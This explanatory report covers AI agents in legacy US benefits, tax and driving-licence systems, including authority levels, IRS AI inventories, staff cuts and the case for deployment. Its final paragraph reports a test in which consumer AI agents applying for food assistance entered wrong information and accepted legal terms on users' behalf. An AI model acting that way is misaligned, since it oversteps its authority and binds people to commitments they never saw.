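# AI Agents in Ageing Benefits, Tax and Licensing Systems, and How They Can Be Overseen

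## How benefits, tax and licensing systems work and why old ones are fragile

Governments use large computer systems to pay benefits, keep tax accounts and issue licences. Programs check records, apply rules, print letters and move money, while staff settle the difficult cases. Some of these programs are more than fifty years old. A legacy system is old software or hardware that an agency still depends on and that is hard to change, document or staff. Modernization means replacing, rewriting or adding to such a system, including moving its data to a new one.

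Agencies are now adding AI to benefits, tax and licensing systems. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has hundreds of uses for it, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). The newest tools being considered are AI agents, which can carry out a task over several steps. People disagree about whether agents belong in these systems and how much power they should have. Much of that disagreement is about how the systems work and where they break.

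### One case through a benefits system

Suppose a cleaner with a child and two part-time jobs loses one of the jobs and applies for help with food and rent. The details differ between countries and programmes, but the application goes through much the same sequence of steps.

She applies online, on paper or at an office, and her answers become fields in a case record, such as household size, rent, income and date of application. The application date often determines when payments start. If her paper form sits in a tray for two weeks and the clerk enters the date of typing instead of the date it arrived, she loses two weeks' money.

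An identity check then compares her name, birth date and identity number with another register. A married name or a swapped digit is enough to cause a mismatch, which puts the case on a worker's list.

The next step is data matching, which means comparing records held by different bodies to find discrepancies. The agency compares the income the claimant declared with the wages her employers reported. If the wage file holds one total per quarter but the benefit rules count income by the month, a job she lost in the first week of the quarter still appears in the total, and she seems to earn more than she said. The discrepancy is a reason to ask her about her income, but it is poor evidence that she lied. Related data problems contributed to the false fraud findings of MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment system.

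The rules engine, software that applies coded eligibility or tax rules to the data in a case, now works out whether she qualifies and for how much. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN as American examples. It traces their typical failures to rules that programmers coded wrongly or to policy whose meaning changed when it was turned into software. A faithfully coded rule can also go wrong when applied to real data. The paper's example is a rule that refuses benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. If the engine's result takes effect with no official judging the case, it is an automated decision.

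She learns the result from a notice, which should give the reason and the deadline for an appeal. The notice may be all she sees of the process, so a stock phrase like "income exceeds limit" leaves her guessing which income the agency counted, and from which month. Payment follows, usually as one line in a large file that the agency sends to a bank or card processor.

Some months later, the case comes up for renewal and the agency asks her to confirm her circumstances. If her reply does not reach the case record by the cut-off date, the software may close the case even though her circumstances have not changed. Closing it is an adverse action, meaning a decision that takes something from a person, such as a denial, suspension, debt, penalty or licence withdrawal.

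She can appeal, and an official then carries out a human review. Such a review can take place before or after a decision takes effect, and in this case it comes after. To do it properly, the official has to reconstruct what data the engine had on the day and which version of the rules it applied. That may be impossible if a later update has overwritten the income field.

### How tax accounts and driving records differ

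A tax account is more like a ledger than a case file. The IRS records each return, payment, penalty or correction as a transaction with a three-digit code. According to the IRS's *Section 8A* (2021), a guide to these codes, they identify each transaction and preserve the account's history. The guide's list of transaction codes is 37 pages long, and separate lists cover collection status, freezes and filing requirements. Reading an account means reading a sequence of codes, some of which suspend or change the effect of others.

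A driving licence record is smaller, but it matters because many other bodies act on it. It holds identifying details, dates of issue and withdrawal, collisions and convictions, according to *Appendix F* from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle agencies. US states exchange ordinary drivers' out-of-state convictions and withdrawals through the system described in AAMVA's *State-to-State (S2S) Verification Service*. A state considering an application can also use a federal index to find any state that has acted against the driver. The index matches records by "probable identification". The federal regulation in the eCFR defines this as a high probability that two records belong to the same person, so some drivers still end up with another person's suspension on their file.

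### What makes an old system brittle

Old systems can be very reliable day to day. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports three filing seasons in a row without an infrastructure outage, on equipment that handles more than 271 million submissions a year. Louisiana's motor vehicle systems, by contrast, were down for 60 days in the year the state replaced a 50-year-old mainframe, according to Government Technology's *Louisiana Commits $54M to Modernize Motor Vehicles Systems*. Old systems are fragile mainly because they are risky to change and poor at handling cases their programmers did not foresee, and less because of outages.

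Much of the code is in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, or in assembly, in which programmers write a processor's instructions almost one at a time. Both still work, but too few people can read them. According to the IRS plan, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, and the employees who know them are eligible to retire. In *Modernizing tax processing systems*, Sieger (2022), the agency's chief information officer, described a "small cadre" of assembly experts who had to keep the current system running while they helped to replace it. She expected the core code for individual returns to be fully converted to Java, a modern language, in fiscal year 2023. The plan for 2027 still lists other parts of the same system for translation out of assembly.

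The rules may exist only in that code. A programmer might add a legislature's amendment to the code, and thirty years later nobody can find a document that explains why the program treats one group of taxpayers differently. Sieger counted over 6,000 logical paths that the conversion had to account for. The IRS uses some of them only once in ten years, so a test on last year's returns could miss them. The IRS's plan includes "logic harvesting", which means working out the rules from the old code. The plan also lists a change in interest rates among the events that require programmers to update code.

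Staff can also give codes meanings that no manual records. Suppose a benefits office has no way to mark a case as "waiting for the landlord's letter". Years ago, someone noticed that an obsolete code for "transferred" keeps the renewal program from closing a case, and the whole office has used it for these waiting cases ever since. A new employee or program following the manual would treat those families as having moved away. The office's habit is a hidden dependency, meaning that a correct decision relies on it but it is not visible in the system making the decision.

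Paper queues and manual fixes can be hidden dependencies too. When an IRS employee enters a correction, it passes through validity checks before it reaches the account. A correction that fails any check becomes an "unpostable" and goes back to staff, who must deal with it within seven business days under IRS's *Part 21. Customer Account Services*. Until then the account lacks the correction, and someone who reads only the account may not realise that one is pending. The queue may also be in another system. The IRS has more than 60 case management systems. A programme to consolidate them began in 2015 but had not retired any by the time of *Although Enterprise Case Management Modernization Has Begun* (2025), a report by the Treasury's tax inspector, TIGTA. The IRS does list the retirement of one system, Entellitrak, among its achievements for the 2025 fiscal year.

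Many old systems work in batches. They collect the day's transactions and run programs over all of them in a fixed order, typically overnight. In the 1960s the IRS flew tapes from its service centres to a computing centre in West Virginia once a week. It kept a weekly cycle for individual accounts for decades, and only planned to move to a daily one for the 2012 filing season, according to *Internal Revenue Service Business Systems Modernization*. Some of its validation work still runs in batches. Batch processing is efficient, but the record on a caseworker's screen may be from the night before, and a wrong rule can affect every case in a run before anyone looks at one.

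Mistakes also spread through the interfaces between systems. Error propagation is the spread of one mistake to many cases, or from one system to others that use its output. The IRS's file of income reports from employers and other third parties is itself a legacy batch system, and its outside users include the Census Bureau and dozens of state and local agencies, according to an IRS document on its replacement. North Carolina's motor vehicle agency runs seven legacy mainframe systems, and about 50 federal, state and local applications connect to them, TechInformed reported from a state audit. These connections also make replacement harder, because each outside application is built for data in the old format, faults included. The North Carolina State Auditor's *Department of Transportation Division of Motor Vehicles IT Modernization* (2025) found that the agency had not yet begun to clean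 its data for the move.

### How much of this is left

The best recent count of the US federal legacy systems that most need modernizing is in *Information Technology* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO asked 24 agencies to list the three legacy systems they most needed to modernize, and they listed 69 in total. It scored these on 16 attributes, including age, vendor support, programming language, security risk and operating cost, and judged 11 to be most in need of modernization. Eight of the 11 use outdated languages, seven have known security weaknesses and four rely on unsupported hardware or software. Two of the 11 belong to the Treasury, are 59 and 51 years old, and use COBOL and assembly.

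GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons. The National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* infers from GAO's descriptions that the older one is the Business Master File, which holds business tax accounts, and that the other is the Integrated Data Retrieval System. More than 60,000 IRS employees use the Integrated Data Retrieval System every day to look up and change taxpayers' accounts. If the inference is right, an agent helping IRS staff with live cases would have to use or work around one of the 11 systems.

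Progress has been slow. GAO listed ten similar systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had completed three of those modernizations, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025). Of the 11 systems on the new list, only three had a plan with all the elements GAO looks for: milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what happens to the old system. Two had no plan. The older Treasury system had a partial plan that didn't cover switching the old system off. In GAO's *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), GAO director Kevin Walsh warned that agencies can end up maintaining both old and new systems. GAO asked Congress to consider requiring plans, but Congress had not passed such a law as of February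 2026, according to the latest update on GAO's page.

The IRS took longer to process paper returns in the 2026 filing season after it lost experienced technology-purchasing staff and updates to key processing systems fell behind schedule, according to a GAO report covered by MeriTalk (2026).

Agencies nominated the 69 systems themselves, so the list cannot be used to estimate how much federal software is in this condition. American states run most of the systems that decide food assistance, unemployment benefits and driving licences, and GAO's federal review provides little information about those.

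### Rules engines, scores, chatbots and agents

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through several steps by using tools such as databases, forms and other software. "AI" also covers much simpler systems, and an argument about one kind often doesn't hold for another.

A fixed rules engine always gives the same answer for the same data, and an expert with enough time can trace that answer to a line of code. A predictive score is an estimate made by software that has learned from past cases. Rystrøm and colleagues cite a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its formula is simple enough for auditors to inspect, but the formulas behind other scores are not. A chatbot writes replies to questions. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could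 take a cut of their workers' tips, but it did not change anyone's file.

An agent might change the file. In the cleaner's case, it could open the wage data, find the quarterly total that conflicts with her form, look up when the job ended, write to her former employer, and correct the record when the employer replied. Each step depends on the one before. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this shifts scrutiny from the single output to the process, so checking results afterwards is no longer enough and somebody has to be able to intervene while the agent works. They add that a language model's explanation of a decision may not reflect the actual basis for it. *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous at present. An agent can also leave the rules engine in place, gathering the facts while the coded rules do the calculation. The calculation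 then stays traceable, and the fact-gathering needs watching.

### Five levels of authority

How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what its operator lets it touch. An agency can grant authority at five levels.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example in a benefits case | What it takes to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up records and change nothing | Collect wage records for a caseworker | Discard the result (a privacy breach stays a breach) |
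| 2. Draft | Write text that has no effect until an official adopts it | Prepare a letter asking for a payslip | Edit or delete the draft |
| 3. Recommend | Propose a decision | Advise the official to refuse a renewal | The official has to notice and disagree |
| 4. Take a reversible action | Change something that staff can cheaply change back | Add a pending note to the case | Remove the note before anyone relies on it |
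| 5. Take an action that is hard to reverse | Change something that is costly to put right | Stop a payment or raise a debt | Appeal, repayment, and sometimes no full remedy |

The closest published scale is in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), which draws on public-sector examples. Its levels run from a model with no tools, to read-only access, to writes that are easy to reverse, and finally to writes that are hard to undo, such as payments and changes to authoritative records. It does not have separate levels for drafting and recommending. The distinction matters in benefits work because a recommendation to refuse someone puts pressure on the official's judgment in a way that a draft letter asking for a payslip does not.

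Safin and Balta keep this scale separate from a second one, which measures how closely people supervise the agent. They adapt the second from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents by the user's role, from an operator who commands each step to an observer who only monitors. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) combines the two in a single scale, which runs from agents whose actions people supervise and can reverse to agents that act unsupervised, even where an action may be irreversible. A single scale is easier to write into a policy, but it blurs the difference between supervision and reversibility. Safin and Balta are surely right that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approves it. A stopped rent payment, for example, is just as hard to restore if a supervisor approved the decision to stop it.

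The line between levels 4 and 5 also moves in an old system, because an action that looks reversible may not stay that way. A worker can clear a status flag in seconds, but if the overnight batch processes it first, the system may close the case and send a notice by post. The change may also pass through an interface to another system. According to a California DMV budget document, the state is building a link, due in February 2027, through which issuing a licence will send other states a request to cancel the driver's old card. An agency that wants to limit an agent to reversible actions therefore has to know what every downstream program does with each field the agent can write to, and in a legacy system that knowledge is often missing.

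Oversight is the ability to see, stop, correct and answer for a decision. To see the closure of the cleaner's case, an official needs a record of the data and steps that led to it. Stopping it means intervening before the batch runs. Correcting it means restoring her payments and fixing the error in any other system that received it. A named person or body must answer for it by explaining the decision and bearing the consequences. An accountability gap exists when nobody can be made to explain a wrong decision, correct it and bear the consequences. This can happen without AI, for instance when a contractor wrote the rule, another agency supplied the wage data, and the caseworker could not override the result.

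## What governments are asking AI to do in these systems now

Most of the AI on record in American tax and benefits agencies has little formal authority. It looks things up, drafts text or gives an official a score to act on, which are the first three of the five levels. The table below sorts eleven uses, or groups of similar uses, by how far along they are and what the AI may do. In eight, the AI informs, sorts or drafts. Published descriptions do not show AI deciding a person's case in any of the eleven, but the descriptions of three are too vague to rule it out. The table leaves out licensing and other countries.

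| Use | Status | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| IRS models that score tax returns for audit or fraud | In use | 3: an official decides whether to pursue the case |
| IRS voice bots and chatbots for taxpayers | In use | 1 |
| IRS model that processes Form 990-N, a short notice from small tax-exempt groups | In use | Unclear |
| IRS tools that explain and translate legacy code | Two retired by September 2025 | 2 |
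| IRS agent that builds fraud cases | Pilot | 2, or 3 if it also recommends an outcome |
| IRS agent that checks cloud software | Not deployed when Treasury listed it | Mostly 3 |
| IRS agent that routes scanned mail | Not deployed when Treasury listed it | 4 |
| State chatbots for Medicaid questions | Arriving in some states | 1 |
| New Hampshire's AI help with unemployment claims | In development | Probably 2 |
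| Florida's AI check on food assistance eligibility | In the 2027 budget | Unclear |
| Kansas's "auto-adjudication" of unemployment claims | In use | 4 or 5, but possibly fixed rules and not AI |

The evidence is much better for the IRS, which has official audits and a public inventory, than for the states. Information about the state projects comes from news reports, which rarely describe what the software can do without an official.

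### Scores, bots and code at the IRS

The fullest account is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS's internal list of AI "use cases", each an application of AI to one business need. The list had 126 active entries in June 2025, compared with the 10 that the IRS reported in August 2022. Part of the increase came from offices being slow to report what they already had, as 43 uses that began before August 2022 reached the list only in 2023 or later. Going by start dates, the number of uses roughly tripled between June 2022 and June 2025, since 84 of the 126 began in that period. This ignores any projects that the IRS dropped. The total has since grown to the hundreds that Cohn reported.

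The IRS listed 77 of these 126 projects (61%) as in development. Taxpayer services were furthest along, with 17 of 24 projects in operation, compared with 18 of 43 for tax compliance and fraud and 14 of 59 for the IRS's internal efficiency.

The compliance and fraud models probably matter most to taxpayers. They search large numbers of returns for anomalies, and in most cases give a return a risk score or recommend an audit or investigation. An official then reviews the output and decides whether to go ahead. That is level 3, but besides advising the official, the score affects which returns the official sees at all. An official who reviews flagged returns one at a time also can't easily tell whether the model flags one group of taxpayers too often. Money reported that IRS policy classifies AI that "informs or influences" whether someone is audited as high-impact. IRS rules call for independent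 reviews of such uses.

An agency can also expand a model's use without adding an entry to the list. The IRS built one model to help select returns for research audits, and two other business units now use it to choose which taxpayers to audit based on apparent risk. All three uses share one entry. GAO argued for separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. IRS officials disagreed because the uses had similar goals. GAO has the better argument, because a model good enough for choosing a research sample may not be good enough for singling out taxpayers as risky.

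Taxpayers are most likely to meet AI on the phone. The IRS had 11 voice bots and two chatbots, and its bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from over 5 million a year earlier. GAO describes them as answering questions, which is level 1. Session counts show how many people used the bots and not how many got the right answer, and TIGTA found the IRS's data on chatbot performance unreliable, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*

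Some of the most relevant tools for old systems worked on legacy code, not taxpayers' cases. They described what the code did and drafted a replacement in a modern language. One worked on the Business Master File, which holds business tax accounts. The IRS expected such tools to reduce its need for staff who know the old languages and to speed up modernization, possibly by years. This is level 2 work, since a programmer can test or reject the draft. But the Treasury's chief information officer said in May 2025 that the IRS had paused its modernization projects to reassess them, and by September the agency had retired two similar code tools from different vendors. He wanted more commercial AI products instead, including a new one for legacy code, but had not asked the IRS's AI governance team whether anything similar already existed.

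### The first agents

Treasury's 2025 public inventory lists 61 AI uses at the IRS, up from 49 a year earlier. Only two are agentic, and neither had been deployed, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

One of the two would look for security and compliance failures in the code that sets up the IRS's cloud computing. It would make recommendations and what the inventory calls "bounded decisions", with people accountable at every level. It would work on infrastructure, so a mistake would affect taxpayers only indirectly.

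The other would decide where to send scanned mail from taxpayers. The IRS hopes it will reduce bottlenecks and errors and adapt easily when the agency adds or removes a downstream system. Routing is a level 4 action because staff can forward a misrouted letter, but someone has to notice the mistake first. If a taxpayer's reply to a notice lands in the wrong queue, her account looks as though she never replied, and the IRS may treat her as having missed a deadline she met. This is the same kind of hidden dependency as the paper form in the tray.

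In November 2026, Jim Clifford, who runs the IRS's return integrity and compliance services, described a third agent, closer to individual cases. Bracken (2026) reported in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that the IRS is piloting the tool to help staff with "rote" tasks after other software has flagged a possible fraud. Machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, which the IRS sorts and compares with other data for signs of identity theft or fraud. The agent would then "build a case" and a person would decide, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026).

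Formally, this is level 2, or level 3 if the agent also suggests an outcome. But the agent's influence on the decision depends on what it puts in the file. Suppose it includes an address that doesn't match but leaves out the taxpayer's letter about moving house. The official is still free to decide either way, but the file is misleading. The article on contestability discusses what the IRS must keep so that the taxpayer can find out what was left out. The minimum seems to be a log of the records the agent opened but did not use.

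Treasury may use more AI agents than its public inventory shows. FedScoop searched the inventory for "collections" and "enforcement" and found nothing, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in spring 2025 that AI would be used to "enhance collections". But agencies can withhold sensitive uses and some research projects from the public list, and in June 2025 the IRS had marked 65 of its 126 uses to be withheld. GAO's auditors saw the full list, so their statement that an official decides on audits and investigations "in most cases" is better evidence than FedScoop's search, though it allows for exceptions.

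FedScoop mentions a machine-learning model, already in use, that processes submissions of Form 990-N. This tool is also hard to classify, because "processing" might mean reading the form into a database or deciding whether to accept it.

### An "AI-first" agency that lost its AI staff

The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. TIGTA (2025) noted that October that Treasury's leaders expected AI to help offset the reductions. In April 2026 the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, told senators that technology had done so, with "less people and better results" (FedScoop, *IRS chief tells receptive Republicans, doubting Democrats*, 2026). GAO found in March 2026 that the IRS had no common measure of whether an AI tool saved staff time or served the agency's goals, so it is hard to check how much AI contributed.

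In October 2026 Bisignano was promoting an "AI-first IRS" to get more out of the agency's staff. The IRS had made more than 4,000 hires during the year, but its headcount had hardly changed (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). "AI-first" is an ambition that an agency could pursue with tools at level 1 or at level 5. Headcount is a poor measure of what the IRS lost. TIGTA considers current staffing in line with historical levels but says the cuts came fast and took many experienced employees (Heckman, 2026, *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*).

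The cuts also fell on the people who build and check AI. The IRS's research and analytics unit told GAO that between January and May 2025 it lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, about a tenth of its staff. The AI governance team lost over three-quarters of its employees and contractors. Half of the technology chief's AI team left, two staffing contracts ended, and the team paused its support for 10 of its 11 projects. The procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in about a month, although about 80% of the IRS's AI uses involve a contractor.

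Losing staff elsewhere can also make AI less useful, at least in audit work, where it depends on the staff Treasury hoped it would replace. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit, because there might be nobody to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce fewer results for training models, and the IRS may need those results to retrain its models when tax law changes.

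Checks on AI weakened during the same period. In early 2025 the governance team stopped its quality reviews of inventory entries for lack of staff. In March the IRS also suspended central reviews of AI projects because federal guidance had changed. It restored some of them in February 2026, but only for high-impact uses.

GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries on the IRS's list. Over a quarter of the entries omitted the benefit the IRS expected, and nearly a tenth lacked basic information such as whether the project was active or in operation.

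The list left out some AI tools entirely, including several that contractors supplied to criminal investigators for gathering online information to build cases. It also omitted the AI that the IRS's contractor ID.me used to verify taxpayers' identities, because officials did not know that ID.me was using AI. An agency that doesn't know its contractor is using AI can't say what level of authority the software has. The IRS later began adding the ID.me uses, but as of May 2025 its procurement office had no plan to search existing contracts for other AI uses.

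In September 2026 TIGTA examined how the IRS tests the data behind its high-impact AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026), drawing on TIGTA's report, reported that the IRS had been checking data quality but had no documentation of the testing for four of the five cases examined. Five cases are too few to support a general failure rate, but an undocumented test is very hard for an auditor to repeat or for a taxpayer's lawyer to challenge. The IRS agreed to standardize its checks and to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI already in use as of November 2026.

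### Benefits: more renewals in 2027

In 2027, US states will have to enforce stricter work requirements and process more frequent renewals for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and SNAP, which provides food assistance. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, Allison Buffett, a health policy analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, says President Trump's One Big, Beautiful Bill has helped push states towards AI. States are giving it some of the time-consuming work that government employees would otherwise do.

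Renewing cases twice a year instead of once can add a lot of work. If a state has 600,000 cases and staff spend 20 minutes on each renewal, the second round adds 200,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 120 full-time employees. The state also has to check who meets the work requirement. If its wage records show pay but not hours, it has to get the hours from elsewhere, which an agent could do. But every extra renewal is another chance to close an eligible person's case by mistake.

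So far, the AI that Axios describes mostly has a peripheral role in these systems. Some states are introducing chatbots that answer Medicaid recipients' questions about eligibility. These chatbots are at level 1, although a wrong answer could still lead someone not to apply. New Hampshire is working to simplify how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim, using Google's Gemini model. If claimants can check the information before submitting it, this is close to level 2, except that the claimant does the checking that an official does elsewhere on the scale.

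Florida could go further. In the 2027 budget, its lawmakers included an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. Axios's description of the item could fit a tool that tells people whether applying is worthwhile (level 1), one that makes a recommendation to a caseworker (level 3), or one whose result stops someone's payments (level 5).

A vague description of a system is a reason to ask questions early, as an older Medicaid case in Arkansas shows. The state handed a level 5 decision, how many hours of home care people received, to an algorithm that nobody in the agency could check. Thousands of people lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued over it, told Axios that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

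Kansas comes closest to letting software decide claims today. Its labour department was still using 1970s technology when the pandemic began, and it replaced the system in 29 months. The old system was available only 65% of the time, while the new one runs 24 hours a day. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that machines now transcribe calls and handle "auto-adjudication", leaving staff the cases that need human judgment. PYMNTS presents Kansas as part of a wider move to bring agentic AI into everyday services, but neither transcription nor auto-adjudication needs an agent.

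Adjudicating a claim means deciding whether it qualifies, so these are presumably automated decisions. They may come from fixed rules, such as approving a claim when the worker and the employer give the same reason for the job loss. It also matters whether the software can refuse claims or only approve some and pass the rest to staff. A wrong refusal leaves someone without money at once. After a wrong approval, the state may later ask for the money back, leaving the claimant in debt for relying on its decision.

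PYMNTS also lists permits among the work state governments now use AI for. A permit tool might check that a form is complete, or it might reject the application, so the mention alone is not enough to place it on the scale.

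## The case for putting agents into old systems now

Some technologists, lawyers and officials want governments to adopt AI agents soon, going well beyond today's bots and risk scores. Agencies already pay people the wrong amounts and keep them waiting, and eligible people miss out because of paperwork. Projects to replace the old systems run for years and often fail. These advocates argue that agents could work with the old systems as they are, read documents that a rules engine can't, and leave a fuller record of each decision than a busy caseworker does. If they are right, waiting for better systems prolongs the harm.

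*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest version of the case. Luukas Ilves is a former chief information officer of Estonia who advises Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, according to a ComplexDiscovery article on a later edition, also titled *The Agentic State*. The paper proposes that agencies give AI agents a goal and let them work out the steps. One agent might have to approve 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning rules. Another would decide routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explain each decision in plain language. Officials would set the targets and handle the exceptions. This arrangement would put the agents at level 4 or 5 on the scale of authority. The paper also raises the question of whether people who insist on a human decision should accept a longer wait.

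Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments improve their services, wants a narrower role for AI. In its paper *The Future of Government Services in an AI-Powered World*, AI reads documents, briefs caseworkers and translates notices, and staff still review the case. Most of this work is at levels 1 to 3, with a few reversible actions such as sending a flagged case to a supervisor.

### What the present system gets wrong

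The payment error rate in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, gives a measured baseline. It was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the programme (USDA, 2026). That was slightly below the previous year's 10.93% (USDA, 2025) but far above the 6% threshold Congress set.

States review about 50,000 case files a year to calculate the rate, and USDA checks roughly half of them again, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*. The rate adds overpayments to underpayments instead of letting them cancel out. If a state overpays one family by $80 and underpays another by $80, its total spending is right but it has made $160 of errors. The rate does not measure fraud, and it leaves out eligible families whom the state wrongly refused, since they received no payment to check.

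The 10.62% error rate describes people and software together, so it is not a measure of human caseworkers alone that an agent has to beat. Rules engines already do much of the calculation, and some errors begin with applicants who misreport their income. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, blames unintentional mistakes by understaffed state agencies using outdated technology. An agent might catch a mistyped payslip, but it would find it harder to detect a job the applicant never mentioned.

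People often lose Medicaid coverage because of paperwork. When states resumed eligibility checks after the pandemic, 17 million people lost coverage for "procedural" reasons, according to *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)* by Propel, which makes an app for people on benefits and has a commercial interest in the subject. In these cases, the state ended coverage without establishing whether the person still qualified, for instance because a form never came back. Some of the 17 million would have lost coverage even if the state had checked.

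The IRS made $21.1 billion of improper payments in 2025 through the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to low earners, according to GAO figures in the Heritage Foundation's *Tens of Billions Lost Each Year in U.S. Welfare Programs*. "Improper" includes payments made without proper verification, so some of that money may have gone to the right people.

The evidence on delay comes mostly from individual incidents rather than a single figure. Kansas's old unemployment system was often unavailable, and during the pandemic several states had to search for COBOL programmers when their unemployment systems crashed.

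### How much help goes unclaimed

Supporters of agents often cite an estimate that Americans leave $140 billion in benefits unclaimed each year. Coccia's *How the National Strategy for Financial Inclusion Can Improve Public Benefit Delivery*, written for the Aspen Institute, gives that figure. Andrew Chrismer, a consultant who urges governments to adopt agents now, repeats it without a source in Route Fifty's *AI agents will transform government services*. InnovateUS's *Meeting People Where They Are* gives $142 billion and attributes this to complicated enrolment, while Penn Today's *Emergency care can help patients get health insurance and unclaimed benefits* gives "at least $60 billion". The calculation behind the $140 billion is hard to trace, so estimates that come with a method are more useful.

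*A Safety Net with 100 Percent Participation* (2023) compares the $220 billion a year that families receive from seven US programmes with the $447 billion they would receive if everyone eligible took part and every programme had enough money for all of them. The $227 billion gap overstates what people fail to claim, because some programmes have limited budgets. Families receive only 15% of the potential benefits from one of these, LIHEAP, which helps with energy bills. When its budget runs out, an easier application changes who gets the money without increasing the total. SNAP is a better target for agents, because anyone who qualifies is entitled to it, but families receive only 71% of the potential amount.

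*The $58 Billion Benefits Gap Affecting Older Adults*, by NCOA, an American charity for older people, covers three programmes. NCOA multiplies the number of low-income older adults who qualify for each benefit but have not enrolled by the benefit's estimated yearly value. This overstates the loss if the people who don't enrol tend to be those who would receive least. That seems likely, because someone due $25 a month has less reason to fill in a long form. Still, the case for agents only requires a loss of tens of billions of dollars, and NCOA's figure makes that plausible without the $140 billion figure.

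It is less clear how much of the money easier applications would recover. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Streamlining applications to social programs unlocks more support for the U.S. families*, CommonHelp, a joint online application for several programmes in Virginia, raised the number of people receiving help from more than one programme by about 57,000, or 4.1%, over three years. Some of them had already been in one programme, and the number of people in only one fell by about 22,000. So paperwork does keep people out, but removing some of it had a modest effect and did not require an agent. An agent that also collected the documents might achieve more. It would do less about stigma, which Policy in Practice's *Missing Out 2025* (2025) lists beside complexity as a reason people in Britain leave £24.1 billion unclaimed.

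### Why now

American states have a financial reason to hurry. From October 2027 in most cases, a state with a SNAP error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its residents' benefits, which the federal government has covered in full. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, 10% would be $200 million. The states' share of SNAP's administrative costs is also rising from 50% to 75%, according to Propel. USDA's food assistance agency has told states that it "encourages and supports" advanced automation, which it thinks could help with workload, staffing and customer service.

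This pressure explains why states are interested, but it also makes success easy to misjudge. APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, cautions in its *Special Statement* (2026) that error rates are sensitive and can fluctuate significantly. A state that buys an agent and sees its error rate fall by a point the next year won't know whether the agent caused the drop.

A Ukrainian contributor to PwC's *Unlocking Tomorrow* argues that every delay in adopting technology has made states slower, more expensive and less relevant. Bisignano defends the IRS's plans on grounds of efficiency. People outside the current US administration also want to automate. The progressive Roosevelt Institute's *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers* sets out how a future administration could automate benefits under existing law, though it relies more on shared digital infrastructure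 and simpler enrolment than on agents.

### Working with old systems instead of waiting for new ones

Supporters of putting agents into old systems now, rather than replacing the systems first, argue that governments have been trying to replace them for decades. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, cites the US Government Accountability Office's finding that federal technology projects "too frequently fail" or run late and over budget, in a government that spends more than $100 billion a year on technology. Caputo blames much of this on procedure, because redesigning a service means changing workflows that regulations prescribe and records that courts rely on, and anyone who loses by the change may sue. The Inter-American Development Bank also found fragmented and poorly connected legacy systems across Latin America and the Caribbean.

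Ilves and colleagues warn governments against spending heavily just to catch up with the present. They argue that agents can interpret scanned PDFs, handwritten notes and databases in mismatched formats, and so can work around poor processes without perfect data integration.

In the cleaner's case, a letter from her former employer might give the date the job ended, but the rules engine cannot read attached letters. An agent could read the letter and pass the engine a corrected monthly income. The agency would not have to change the wage file or the engine.

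Code for America would go further and let the documents serve as the application. The cleaner would upload her payslip and lease. A model would identify each document, extract the figures that matter for eligibility, and ask her about anything missing or ambiguous. The caseworker would then get a complete file instead of a stack of scans. Some supporters also expect AI to speed up the replacement of old systems by rewriting their code.

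Propel tried something close to this from the applicant's side, asking leading consumer agents to apply for SNAP. The agents found the right websites and started the application, and at their best they uploaded documents and noticed discrepancies. But they also entered wrong information and agreed to legal terms on the user's behalf. The test supports the claim that agents can get through old interfaces, but gives less reason to trust what they enter. Propel concluded that agents should prepare forms for people to check, and should never sign a legal statement unless the user has seen the full text.

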